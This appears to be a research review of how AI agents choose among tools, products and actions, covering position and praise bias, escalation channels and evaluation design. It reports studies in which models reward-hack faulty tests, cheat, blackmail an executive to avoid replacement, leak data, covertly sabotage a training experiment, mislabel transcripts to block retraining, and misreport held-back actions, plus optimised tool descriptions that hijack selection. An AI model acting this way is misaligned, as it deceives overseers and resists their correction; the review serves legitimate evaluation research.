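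Parameters probably matter more than the scrambling experiments suggest, because those experiments didn't change the parameter names. Li and colleagues changed one part of a listing at a time, and changes to the parameter list had the largest and most consistent effects. In one test, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. Renaming it from "to" to "recipient_id" cut the renamed tool's share to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%.

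The models' choices may have been sensible, since "recipient_id" suggests an internal code and the requests gave only an email address. The drop disappeared when both listings explained the field in the same words. Another test suggests that the choices depended on whether each tool fitted the request. When the request was to copy in a second person, all five models chose the only tool with a CC field every time, even when it was listed second.

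### Filter first, then pick at random

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues propose separating the decision about which tools can do the job from the choice among them. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the list of tools and returns only the suitable ones. The software then picks one of these at random, so neither position nor wording can influence the final choice.

The filter was tested on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, two to five of them suitable. More than 99% of the tools it returned were suitable, and it found 89% of all the suitable ones. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the remedy reduced bias towards particular tools from 0.34 to 0.11 and bias towards positions from 0.42 to 0.08.

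The fairness of the random step depends on the filter. When only two tools were suitable, the filter found 77% of them, and if it misses one of the two, the other is chosen every time. The overall figure of 89% would be the same whether the misses were spread evenly across providers or always hit the same ones, so it doesn't show that the filter is unbiased, although Blankenstein and colleagues take it as a sign that it is.

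### Are equal shares the right standard?

Choosing each tool equally often is a reasonable standard when the tools are identical. The user loses nothing, and no provider loses business because of how its tool is described or where it appears on the list. The standard fails when the tools differ in ways that matter to the user.

Suppose one of five services succeeds 95% of the time and the other four succeed 75% of the time. An agent that always picks the best service gets the worst possible bias score, 0.8, while an agent that picks all five equally often gets a perfect score of 0 but succeeds 79% of the time. Similarly, if all five give identical results and one charges half as much, an agent can score 0 only by spreading its purchases evenly, which wastes the user's money.

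Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, but their measure counts any departure from choosing each tool equally often as bias. They did not analyse the tools' price, speed or error rates. Some of the favouritism could therefore reflect real differences in quality that the models had learned about in training, although nothing in the study shows this.

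Real tools that look alike can perform very differently. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran ten tools from the Apify store, all advertised as sources of Amazon data, on the same 360 questions. Picking a tool at random would answer 28% of the questions, while always picking a suitable tool would answer 98%. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding agents, answered 87% to 89% when they chose from the vendors' own descriptions. They chose the most capable tool about 63% of the time, which the bias measure would count as bias.

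A filter would remove some of the bad tools before the random pick, so the remedy would answer more than 28% of the questions. But removing the four tools that answered no questions and picking at random among the other six would still answer only about 47%. To do much better, the filter would have to identify from the descriptions which tool can answer each question. Tang and colleagues told the agents that all the tools cost the same, so their study provides no evidence about price.

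A tool's reliability can also change while an agent is working. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of equivalent scheduling tools, only one of which worked at any time. The group that worked changed without warning during a 90-turn session. An agent choosing groups at random would pick the right one a third of the time.

Ye scored how consistently each agent used the working group of tools across all the changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. An instruction to reuse the tool that last succeeded, and to switch after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The instruction had little effect on two less capable models. GPT-5.5's low starting score understates how well it did, because it often called the working group alongside others and still completed most of its tasks.

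Random choice therefore makes most sense as a tie-breaker, after the agent has compared whatever it knows about price and reliability.

### Does praise get a tool picked?

Ordinary sales language can greatly change which tool a model chooses, even when it contains no information. In *Advertising to Agents*, first posted in May 2026, Wang gave GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini pairs of listings for tools that did the same job. One listing in each pair added praise that included no numbers or claims about what the tool could do, and neutral filler kept the two about equally long. The model had to call one of the tools, and every pair appeared in both orders.

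The table shows how much each addition raised a tool's share, in percentage points. The results cover 11 applications for nano but only three for mini.

| Addition | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
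| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable fact | The resolution of the forecast | +28 | +40 |

With all four kinds of praise, nano chose the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini chose it 90% of the time, up from 47%. A single superlative worked about as well as a checkable fact. Authority had no statistically significant effect on nano, and promised outcomes had none on either model.

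Wang also held back three applications until the analysis was settled. In those applications, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind had a significant effect. The sample was smaller, so the tests could have missed moderate effects.

An earlier exploratory study compared sales-heavy tool listings with neutral ones on five models. The models chose the sales-heavy tool between 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of the time. These listings were also longer and included words such as "fastest", so the results do not isolate the effect of praise. A "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, while a warning in the prompt helped only Claude.

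Blankenstein and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between the number of promotional words in a listing and how often models chose the tool. Both results can be right, because real listings differ in many ways at once, and in a sample of 50 tools those differences can hide the effect of promotional words.

When two tools are otherwise identical, choosing the praised one does the user no harm, so Wang also praised tools that could not do the job. Neither model ever chose a praised tool that lacked the required region or language. But when the tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise increased how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst with files, choosing a tool with a 5 MB limit for a 300 MB file in 80% of trials.

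Showing the limit in a separate field and removing the praise raised nano's correct choices on these tasks from 49% to 88%. Nano chose correctly 84% of the time from ordinary prose without praise, so most of the gain came from removing the praise. Someone trying to manipulate an agent can go further than ordinary advertising. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports edits that made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often.

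### Has anyone tested a decoy tool?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether adding a dominated tool changes an agent's choice between two others. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) examines how new tools change an agent's selection, but it scores only whether the tool finally selected can do the job, so a switch from one suitable tool to another would not affect the score.

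Anand and Chattaraj (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*. They added worse versions of real tools to the action sets of eight models, such as a weather tool that covered only Mumbai and a news search limited to 2023. The added tools received 1% of calls from Claude Opus 4.8, 18% from GPT-5.2, 31% from GPT-4.1 and 38% from Llama 3.1 8B. Models were most likely to choose the ones that claimed advanced capabilities the task didn't need.

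Anand and Chattaraj counted only calls to the planted tools, not shifts among the others, but one of their results hints at a decoy effect. GPT-5.2 made 82% of its calls to real tools when each task included only some kinds of planted tool, and 88% when it included all six. Adding bad options raised the share of the good ones, which violates regularity. Four of the other five commercial models showed the same change, but Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite. This evidence is weak because each task could involve several calls, and earlier calls can affect later ones.

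Blankenstein and colleagues may already have data for a partial test of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They gave Qwen3 235B different subsets of the five sentiment-analysis tools and found that bias depended more on which tools were listed than on how many. Luce's rule also predicts this, since two equally strong tools would split the choices evenly while a strong and a weak one would not. Comparing the odds between the same two tools across subsets would show whether IIA fails, but they do not report that comparison.

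A direct test could use the transcription services from the opening example:

| Menu | Added tool | Dominated by | Prediction if decoys work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (95% accurate, $30) and B (88%, $12) | none | | baseline |
| A, B and C | 80%, $12 | B | B gains |
| A, B and D | 95%, $36 | A | A gains |
| A, B and E | 80%, $36 | both | neither gains |

The experimenter would first adjust the prices until the agent chose A and B about equally often. Each tool would have a neutral name, and the tools on each menu would appear in every possible order. The experimenter would run each menu about 400 times, using varied requests. Menu E would test whether a longer list alone changes the choice.

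The test should put the tools directly into the prompt so that the search step cannot remove B from the list. A second round could restore the search step and measure its added effect. A third could describe the services in sentences instead of numbers, since verbal descriptions weakened the attraction effect in people.

To tell whether a shift is a mistake, we would also need the request to include how much accuracy is worth to the user. If each extra percentage point is worth $2, A's extra accuracy is worth $14 but costs $18. B is then the better choice by $4 on every menu in the table, so an agent that switches to A when D appears has made an error.

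## What happens when an agent is given an acceptable way out?

Agents usually misbehave less when their action set includes an acceptable way out, and in some experiments the misconduct nearly disappears. The effect varies a lot between models, and part of it comes from the instructions that accompany the new option. Agents often ignore a way out that nobody has pointed out to them.

Suppose an agent is reconciling a company's accounts, and the receipt for a $400 payment is missing. Its tools let it invent an entry, delete the payment or mark the accounts as complete, all of which would be wrong. If it invents an entry, an observer learns only which bad action it picked, which isn't enough to call it dishonest. If the agent is then given an escalation channel that sends a question to the finance office, and uses it, its conduct has improved without any retraining.

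Even without an escalation channel, the agent could have stopped and written in its reply that a receipt was missing. Such a channel often just lists something the agent could already do.

### Coding tasks with faulty tests

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests. Most of the tests rejected some correct solutions, for example by accepting only one answer where the problem allowed several. A run counted as improper if the agent wrote known answers into its program instead of solving the problem, or if it changed the test files, behaviour that researchers call reward hacking.

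Gomez varied whether agents had an escalation tool, which sent a human reviewer a report on what was wrong and what the agent had tried, and whether a written policy prohibited improper solutions. Each model tried each problem five times in each of the four conditions, for 45 runs per model and 360 runs in total per condition. The table shows the percentage of improper runs.

| Model | Neither | Tool only | Policy only | Both |
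|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 38 | 31 | 24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 38 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight | 23.6 | 15.0 | 9.7 | 5.3 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with the tool alone, but only by two runs and one run out of 45, respectively, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash's improvement with both additions is hard to credit to the way out, because the model never used the tool in that condition.

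The models solved about as many problems as before. Independent checks found correct solutions in 50.6% of runs with neither addition and 52.5% with both, though a loss of about five points is within the margin of error. With both additions, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a fault in 24 runs and still submitted a correct solution in ten of them.

The definition of an improper run is strict. In 70 of the 95 runs where an agent changed a test file, its solution was correct, and some readers will see the change as repairing a broken test. Excluding those 70 runs lowers the four overall rates to 15.3%, 10.6%, 4.7% and 3.6%, in the same order.

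There were only nine problems, and with neither addition, the share of improper runs ranged from 2.5% on one to 77.5% on another. In an analysis that allowed for this variation, the two additions together still cut the odds of an improper run by a factor of about 5.6, with a 95% interval from 2 to 15. All nine problems came from competitive programming, so the result may not carry over to other work.

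Gomez also screened 14 models and dropped six that rarely misbehaved, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The starting rate of 23.6% is therefore higher than it would be for current models in general.

### The tool or the words around it?

The prompt for the tool-only condition announced the tool and also described reporting a problem as "always preferable to gaming the tests". The tool's description mentioned tests that conflict with the requirements, which hints that the tests may be at fault. In a fifth condition, Gomez gave the models a short instruction to avoid improper solutions, with no tool and no policy document. The rate was 16.9%, barely above the 15.0% with the tool. Finding out what the tool itself contributes would require a neutral description of it.

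Agents filed reports in 16.4% of the tool-only runs. Luce's rule, used here as a rough check, predicts that these reports would replace proper and improper runs in proportion to their shares, lowering the improper share from 23.6% to 19.7%. It fell to 15.0%, which is 17 fewer runs than predicted. The tool may have attracted mainly agents that were heading for an improper solution, or the advice may have changed what the other agents did. Some of the gap may also be chance.

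Gomez warns that an alternative may not be enough on its own. In every condition, agents could have mentioned the faulty tests in their submitted answer. Across all 1,800 runs, they raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments 44% of the time, but in their answers only 12% of the time. Adding the policy raised use of the tool from 16.4% to 26.4% of runs. The wording probably helped too, because the combined prompt told agents that they must report a conflict and that doing so would not count as failing.

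The tool and the policy do not seem to strengthen each other's effect on misconduct. Alone, the tool cut the odds of an improper run by a factor of about 2.1, and the policy by a factor of about 4.1. If the two effects were independent, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 8.8, which is close to the measured 9.2.

### A way to stop trying

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found a larger effect in some models from 2025. They altered tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Normally, agents that failed got feedback and had to keep trying. When they could instead flag the task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1.

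Part of this drop is mechanical. Flagging ended the run at once, so an agent that flagged early had no later chance to cheat.

The wording of the prompt could matter just as much. On a set of simpler tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, while o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. That prompt told the agent to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the instructions, so it also offered a way out, though in the prompt text rather than as a tool.

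### The blackmail scenario

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* described a simulation in which an agent handles a company's email. The agent learns that an executive plans to replace it that day and finds compromising information about him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4o did so in 15%. When the researchers removed both the threat and any conflict of goals, none of the 16 models tested blackmailed him.

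The researchers had deliberately ruled out the alternatives. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody above him could be reached. This steered any misconduct toward one behaviour that the researchers could count and compare across models. They acknowledge that real workplaces usually offer more choices.

In an earlier study, from 2025, Gomez restored one of those alternatives by adding an escalation channel to the scenario. This cut the rate of harmful actions across ten models from 38.73% to 1.21%. In Anthropic's version of the scenario, direct instructions against such conduct lowered Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their results are only loosely comparable.

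### Better conduct or an easier test?

The agents in the blackmail scenario could always avoid harm by doing nothing and being replaced, but they had no harmless option that might still protect their goal. The original version therefore tests whether an agent will accept failure rather than do harm. Adding a channel changes the test to whether the agent will do harm when it has a harmless alternative to try first. This second test is easier, and passing it does not show that an agent would pass the first.

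The drop is still an improvement for a company that can provide a working channel, because the agent's actions are what matter to the people affected. But the result is weak evidence of what happens when nobody reads the reports or the reviewer says no.

Some scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) come close to testing a refusal. In one, an agent believes its company is publishing a misleading safety claim, and the company's leaders consider its warning and reject it. In nine of 260 runs across 13 models, the agent itself tried to send confidential information outside the company. That count excludes runs in which the agent helped an employee do so, as Claude Opus 4.5 did once.

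The result was worse in another scenario, where the agent's objections to a training experiment had already failed and its manager had restricted where it could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, although it could have openly refused to help. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the ten other models never did. Lynch and colleagues had developed the scenario partly on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have inflated the difference. Still, the result suggests a model can return to misconduct after an escalation fails.

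### Misconduct that remains

Misbehavior is better evidence of an agent's character when the agent had an easy way to decline. Lynch and colleagues tested this by asking models to label 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but according to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with this label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

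| Model | Wrong label, two options | Wrong label, with an option to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 26.7% |

Claude Mythos Preview looks the worst of the three models when given only two labels and the best when given the extra option. The remaining wrong labels depended on what the prompt said the labels would lead to. When the prompt said instead that "compliant" labels would discourage the behaviour, at most 3.3% of the Claude models' labels were wrong. Ordinary misreading of the transcripts would not explain that change.

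With the extra option to decline, the Claude models gave fewer wrong labels because they mostly declined, but they never gave the correct one. A stricter definition of compliance worked better for Opus 4.8, which then labelled 92.2% of cases correctly with no option to decline. GPT-5.5 never declined in the three-option test and was right 86.7% of the time. That comparison is unfair to the Claude models because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

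### Do agents stop when a task is impossible?

An agent can use a way out only if it notices that it needs one. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair could go ahead, while the other had a single change that made it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The agents had no special tool for stopping, so they had to refuse or ask for clarification in their reply.

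The 17 models made the right decision on 80.6% of the tasks that could go ahead, but on only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall result, with both decisions right in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that decided at random would get at most 25%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost as high as Gemini and was the only model that did better at stopping than at proceeding. Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

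The failures were not equally serious. On tasks where agents should have stopped, they went ahead without objecting in 19.7% of runs. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but did not say they were stopping, which leaves the user uninformed but does less damage. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of runs, they acted and then told the user they had held back. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

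In 74% of failures where the problem came to light only during the work, a tool had already returned the relevant information, but the agent carried on. Running the same tasks with an escalation tool would show how much listing escalation as an option helps.

Gomez describes a related study by Luo, Wen and Wang in which most of the 13 models stopped on fewer than half of the tasks they should have abandoned. When they did stop, they often stopped late.

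Listing a way out does not guarantee that a model will use it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) covers selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose it when a solution existed. When none existed, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%.

### Moral dilemmas with four options

Tests of a model's values often leave out the options that a thoughtful person would look for. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept a central aim from each side. The other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. Five people and 15 models judged each dilemma, with the options shuffled.

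People wrote the added options for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. The table shows how often each group chose either of the added options.

| Who chose | Options written by people | Options written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Average of 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |

Someone choosing at random would pick one of the two added options half the time. People picked them somewhat more often than that, whether humans or GPT-5 had written them. The models picked the human-written options less often than chance and the GPT-5 options far more often than chance.

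The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so this does not prove that the models favoured GPT-5's writing. The researchers also filtered GPT-5's suggestions but kept every complete pair that people wrote. However, people chose both sets about equally often, so the GPT-5 options were not simply better by human standards. An experimenter who asks a model to write the way out may therefore overestimate how often agents would take one that a person wrote.

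The added options also changed which values the choices expressed. In the dilemmas about human conflicts, the share of GPT-5's choices that expressed freedom fell by 7.1 percentage points when four options were available, compared with 0.8 points for people. A two-option test would have given a different picture of what GPT-5 values.

### Forced choices and neutral answers

Questionnaires about values have a similar problem when they force a model to take a side. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) was an early paper to criticise this constraint as unnatural, since users rarely make a model pick from a fixed list of opinions.

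An apparent preference can disappear when a model is allowed to give a neutral answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in different countries. Its answers produced a ranking of countries when it had to favour one side, but it consistently rated the lives as equal when it could give a neutral answer. The forced ranking shows how the model breaks a tie and is poor evidence of a strong preference, though it may still matter if an agent ever has to choose between two people.

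Many models give neutral answers when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their priorities and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were neutral.

Some evidence also suggests that forced choices do little harm. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports that adding a neutral option to tests of social bias rarely changed the measured preference by more than five percentage points. When the models took a side, they split much as they had in the forced version. Both findings can be true, because the odds between two answers can stay the same while most responses move to the neutral one. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier studies that disagree on whether forced choices strengthen or weaken the differences between models.

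### Which conclusions need a longer list?

A short list of options is enough to show that a behaviour can occur. The forum post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial tests on the grounds that they are meant to find out what a model can do and which framings lead it to do so, not what it typically does. The blackmail scenario served that purpose even though its options were unrealistically narrow.

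To estimate how often an agent will misbehave in deployment, testers need to give it the same set of actions it will have there. If the deployed agent can contact a supervisor, a rate measured without that option may be far too high. If nobody monitors that channel at night, the test should include runs where the agent gets no reply.

Rankings of models also need the longer list, because adding an option can reverse them. In the coding experiment, with neither addition, Gemini 3.5 Flash acted improperly in 24% of runs and Grok 4.5 in 38%. With the tool alone, the rates were 29% for Gemini and 11% for Grok. A buyer who compared the two models using only the first test could have chosen the wrong one for a workplace with an escalation channel.

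The same caution applies to claims that a model prefers harm to failure, or one group of people to another. To support the first claim, an evaluator should check whether the model still does harm when it can decline or ask for help. To support the second, the evaluator should also let the model choose a neutral answer and, where the situation allows one, a compromise.

Evaluations should also keep the short list of options, because if every test includes an easy way out, the evaluator can't learn what the agent does without one. For the blackmail scenario, this means reporting both 38.73% and 1.21%, along with the options the agents had in each case.

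## Who can steer an agent through its options, and how far?

Anyone who writes part of an agent's menu can steer the agent, often strongly. In a mock online shop, moving a product from the worst position on the page to the best raised its estimated share of GPT-4.1's choices from 4% to 37%. Users can undo much of this steering by saying what they want, but only among the options that reach the agent.

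Four parties usually have a hand in the menu:

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Platform, such as a shop or tool registry | The shortlist, the order and badges such as "Overall Pick" |
| Seller or tool provider | The wording of its listings and how many near-duplicates it publishes |
| Developer, who builds and runs the agent | The agent's instructions, action set and defaults |
| User | The request and any stated preferences |

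One company can play several of these parts. A travel site that runs its own booking assistant is both platform and developer.

### Position and badges

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACES, a mock shop built to measure what influences a shopping agent's choices. The agent saw eight products of one kind, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, and had to buy one for a user who had stated no requirements. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, assigned badges at random, and varied each product's price, rating and number of reviews. Three models from 2025, with reasoning off, each made nearly 4,000 choices.

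Allouah and colleagues then fitted a multinomial logit to estimate the effect of each position, badge and attribute. The first two rows below apply their estimates to eight identical products, which would each have a 12.5% share if position did not matter. The next three rows start from a product with a 10% share.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the best position | 27% | 37% | 20% |
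| Share in the worst position | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| 10% becomes, with a "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 10% becomes, with an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| 10% becomes, with a rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price rise that a move to the top row offsets | 113% | 91% | 17% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A platform therefore can't sell the "best" place on a page without knowing which model will process the page.

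The logit model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which language models often violate, so the figures are best read as averages over the pages tested.

Telling the agent to ignore position had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only weakened the row effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position effects were also strong when the agents read a plain ranked list instead of a picture of a page, so they do not come from how the models process images.

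The response to the "Overall Pick" badge is harder to call a mistake. In ACES the badge was assigned at random, but a real shop may award it for good reasons. Still, the platform decides what the badge means and can change that without telling anyone.

### Missing the better product

In some of the ACES tests, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating, which made it the only right answer. An agent picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

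| Model | Failed when one product was 1% cheaper | Failed when one was 10% cheaper | Failed when one was rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Newer models mostly did better, though Claude Sonnet 4 missed the higher rating four times as often as its predecessor. Sometimes the agents failed to detect the difference, and sometimes they detected it but explained it away, for example by treating the lower price as a display error or by choosing the "standard" price.

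Missing a 1% discount costs the buyer almost nothing. It matters more to the seller, who made a strictly better offer and still lost the sale to a rival, perhaps one listed higher on the page.

### What a small shift adds up to

Suppose one model makes a million purchases, and a change to the page raises a product's share of them by 5 percentage points. That shifts 50,000 sales to the product. If each of those buyers pays $5 more as a result, they lose $250,000 in total, and few of them will notice.

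An average shift of 5 points would move as many sales among a million human shoppers as among a million agents. But copies of one model, unlike people, share the same habits, so a seller who discovers one can exploit it on every purchase the copies make.

When competing models share the market, changing a product's position has less overall effect. By the ACES estimates, a product that moves from the second column of the top row to the first gains 25 points with GPT-4.1 and loses about 15 with Claude Sonnet 4. If the two models made equal numbers of purchases, the net gain would be about 5 points.

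A model update can also redirect sales without any action by sellers. While Allouah and colleagues were writing up their results, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, but the release clearly favoured the top row. One fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The release's preference for the top row then grew between August and September 2025, although the model's name stayed the same.

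### What sellers can do with words

A seller can rewrite its listing, though it usually can't choose where the listing appears on the page. Allouah and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which rival products sold well and had it revise the title of one product in each category, using only that product's real features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

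The gains varied widely around the average. In three quarters of the 24 combinations of product and buyer, the new title made no significant difference, while in the rest it added between 9 and 24 percentage points to the product's share. A new title raised a mousepad's share by 22 points with GPT-4.1 but by only 5 with Claude Sonnet 4. Only one seller rewrote its title each time. If all eight did, they could not all gain share, because the shares must add up to 100%.

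Software tool providers can go beyond ordinary promotional wording. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that deliberately optimised descriptions can win one tool most of the calls that equally capable tools would otherwise share. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) found that a provider can keep rival tools from reaching the model by crowding the shortlist.

### Are agents easier to sway than people?

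The best direct comparison comes from ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) used it to run over 80,000 trials with 17 models. Each agent looked at two similar products in separate browser tabs and put one in the cart. In most trials, one product carried an extra sentence, such as a claim that it was a best seller or a review site's top pick.

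Thirty people also made 50 choices each from the same pairs. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each feature raised a product's chance of being chosen. The last column comes from pairs that the researchers had given equal ratings and prices.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra sentence | Extra sentence, all else equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 37 | 56 |
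| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43 | 32 | 30 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 1 | 10 |
| People | 5 | 9 | 10 | not tested |

Only the extra sentence had a statistically significant effect on people. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more biased than people on every dimension they measured. The gap is large for ratings and prices, but much of it shouldn't be called bias, because most users would want an agent to choose the cheaper or better-rated of two similar products.

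The claim does not hold across models for the extra sentences. In the condition that people also faced, nine of the 17 models responded less than people did. There are no human results to compare with the very large effects in the last column, which come from pairs where following the sentence left the user little or no worse off.

The sentences also differed in kind. One of the most effective offered two items for the price of one, which changes the price and so is not a nudge in the usual sense. The strongest was the review site's endorsement, which would be useful information if it were true.

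Order also affected choices between products with equal ratings. Most models leaned towards the product they viewed second, while GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first almost regardless of what it was. GPT-5 showed no significant order effect on these pairs.

### Pricing a sentence

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a buyer might overpay because of one added sentence. A choice between equal products shows only that the sentence can break a tie. The researchers gave a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price in steps of a few per cent until the model chose it only half the time. They call this premium the sentence's price-equivalent. Across 113,472 trials, each product appeared equally often in each position and had the sentence as often as the other did.

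The results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choosing headphones.

| Added sentence | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral statement | about 100% | 2.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 95% | 1.6% |
| Best seller, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% |
| Nine in ten buyers keep it (rival: one in ten returns it) | 72% | 22.3% |

The neutral statement and the best-seller claim appear equally influential when prices are equal. When the favored product costs more, GPT-4o stops following the neutral statement almost immediately but follows the best-seller claim up to a premium of about $17 on a $130 pair of headphones. The last row is the clearest case of a pure menu effect because both products were presented with the same fact in different words, whereas the best-seller claim offers some evidence of quality.

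A price-equivalent depends on how much the model cares about price as well as on the sentence. Suppose the log-odds of choosing the product with the sentence are

L = b − s × g

where b is the pull of the sentence, g is the premium in per cent, and s is the model's sensitivity to price. The price-equivalent is the premium at which L is zero, which is b / s. A sentence with a pull of 2 nats is worth 10% to a model with a sensitivity of 0.2, but only 2% to a model with a sensitivity of 1. Claude Sonnet found an expert endorsement attractive when prices were equal, but a premium of just 1.6% was enough to cancel it.

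Sensitivity also depends on the menu, which helps explain why the figures are so much higher in ACES, where an "Overall Pick" badge offset price rises of 65% to 138%. The ACES products differed in brand, features and reviews, so price was one consideration among many. Buecheler and colleagues used nearly identical products, where a small price gap gives a model a clear reason to switch. Sellers can therefore probably overcharge more when their products are hard to compare.

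The same method can measure how much extra a model will pay for a product because it is listed first, a position the platform controls. This premium was at most 3.2% for the price-sensitive models and 14% for GPT-4o mini. Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B barely responded to price and kept choosing the first product at premiums above 80%.

An expert endorsement was worth 1.5% for Jev, the hosted decision model, compared with 19.8% for GPT-4o, but a claim of over 100,000 customers was worth 15.4% for Jev. Presenting the same products in a different data format raised the value of the 10,000-customer claim from 2.0% to 10.8%. These percentages are rough because there were only six pairs of products in each of two categories, but the sentences ranked in mostly the same order when Buecheler and colleagues reworded the task.

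### Have sellers already adapted?

The text of sellers' listings has changed in a way that makes models' decisions easier to predict, at least on the craft marketplace Etsy. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, compared about one million listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with five million from after it.

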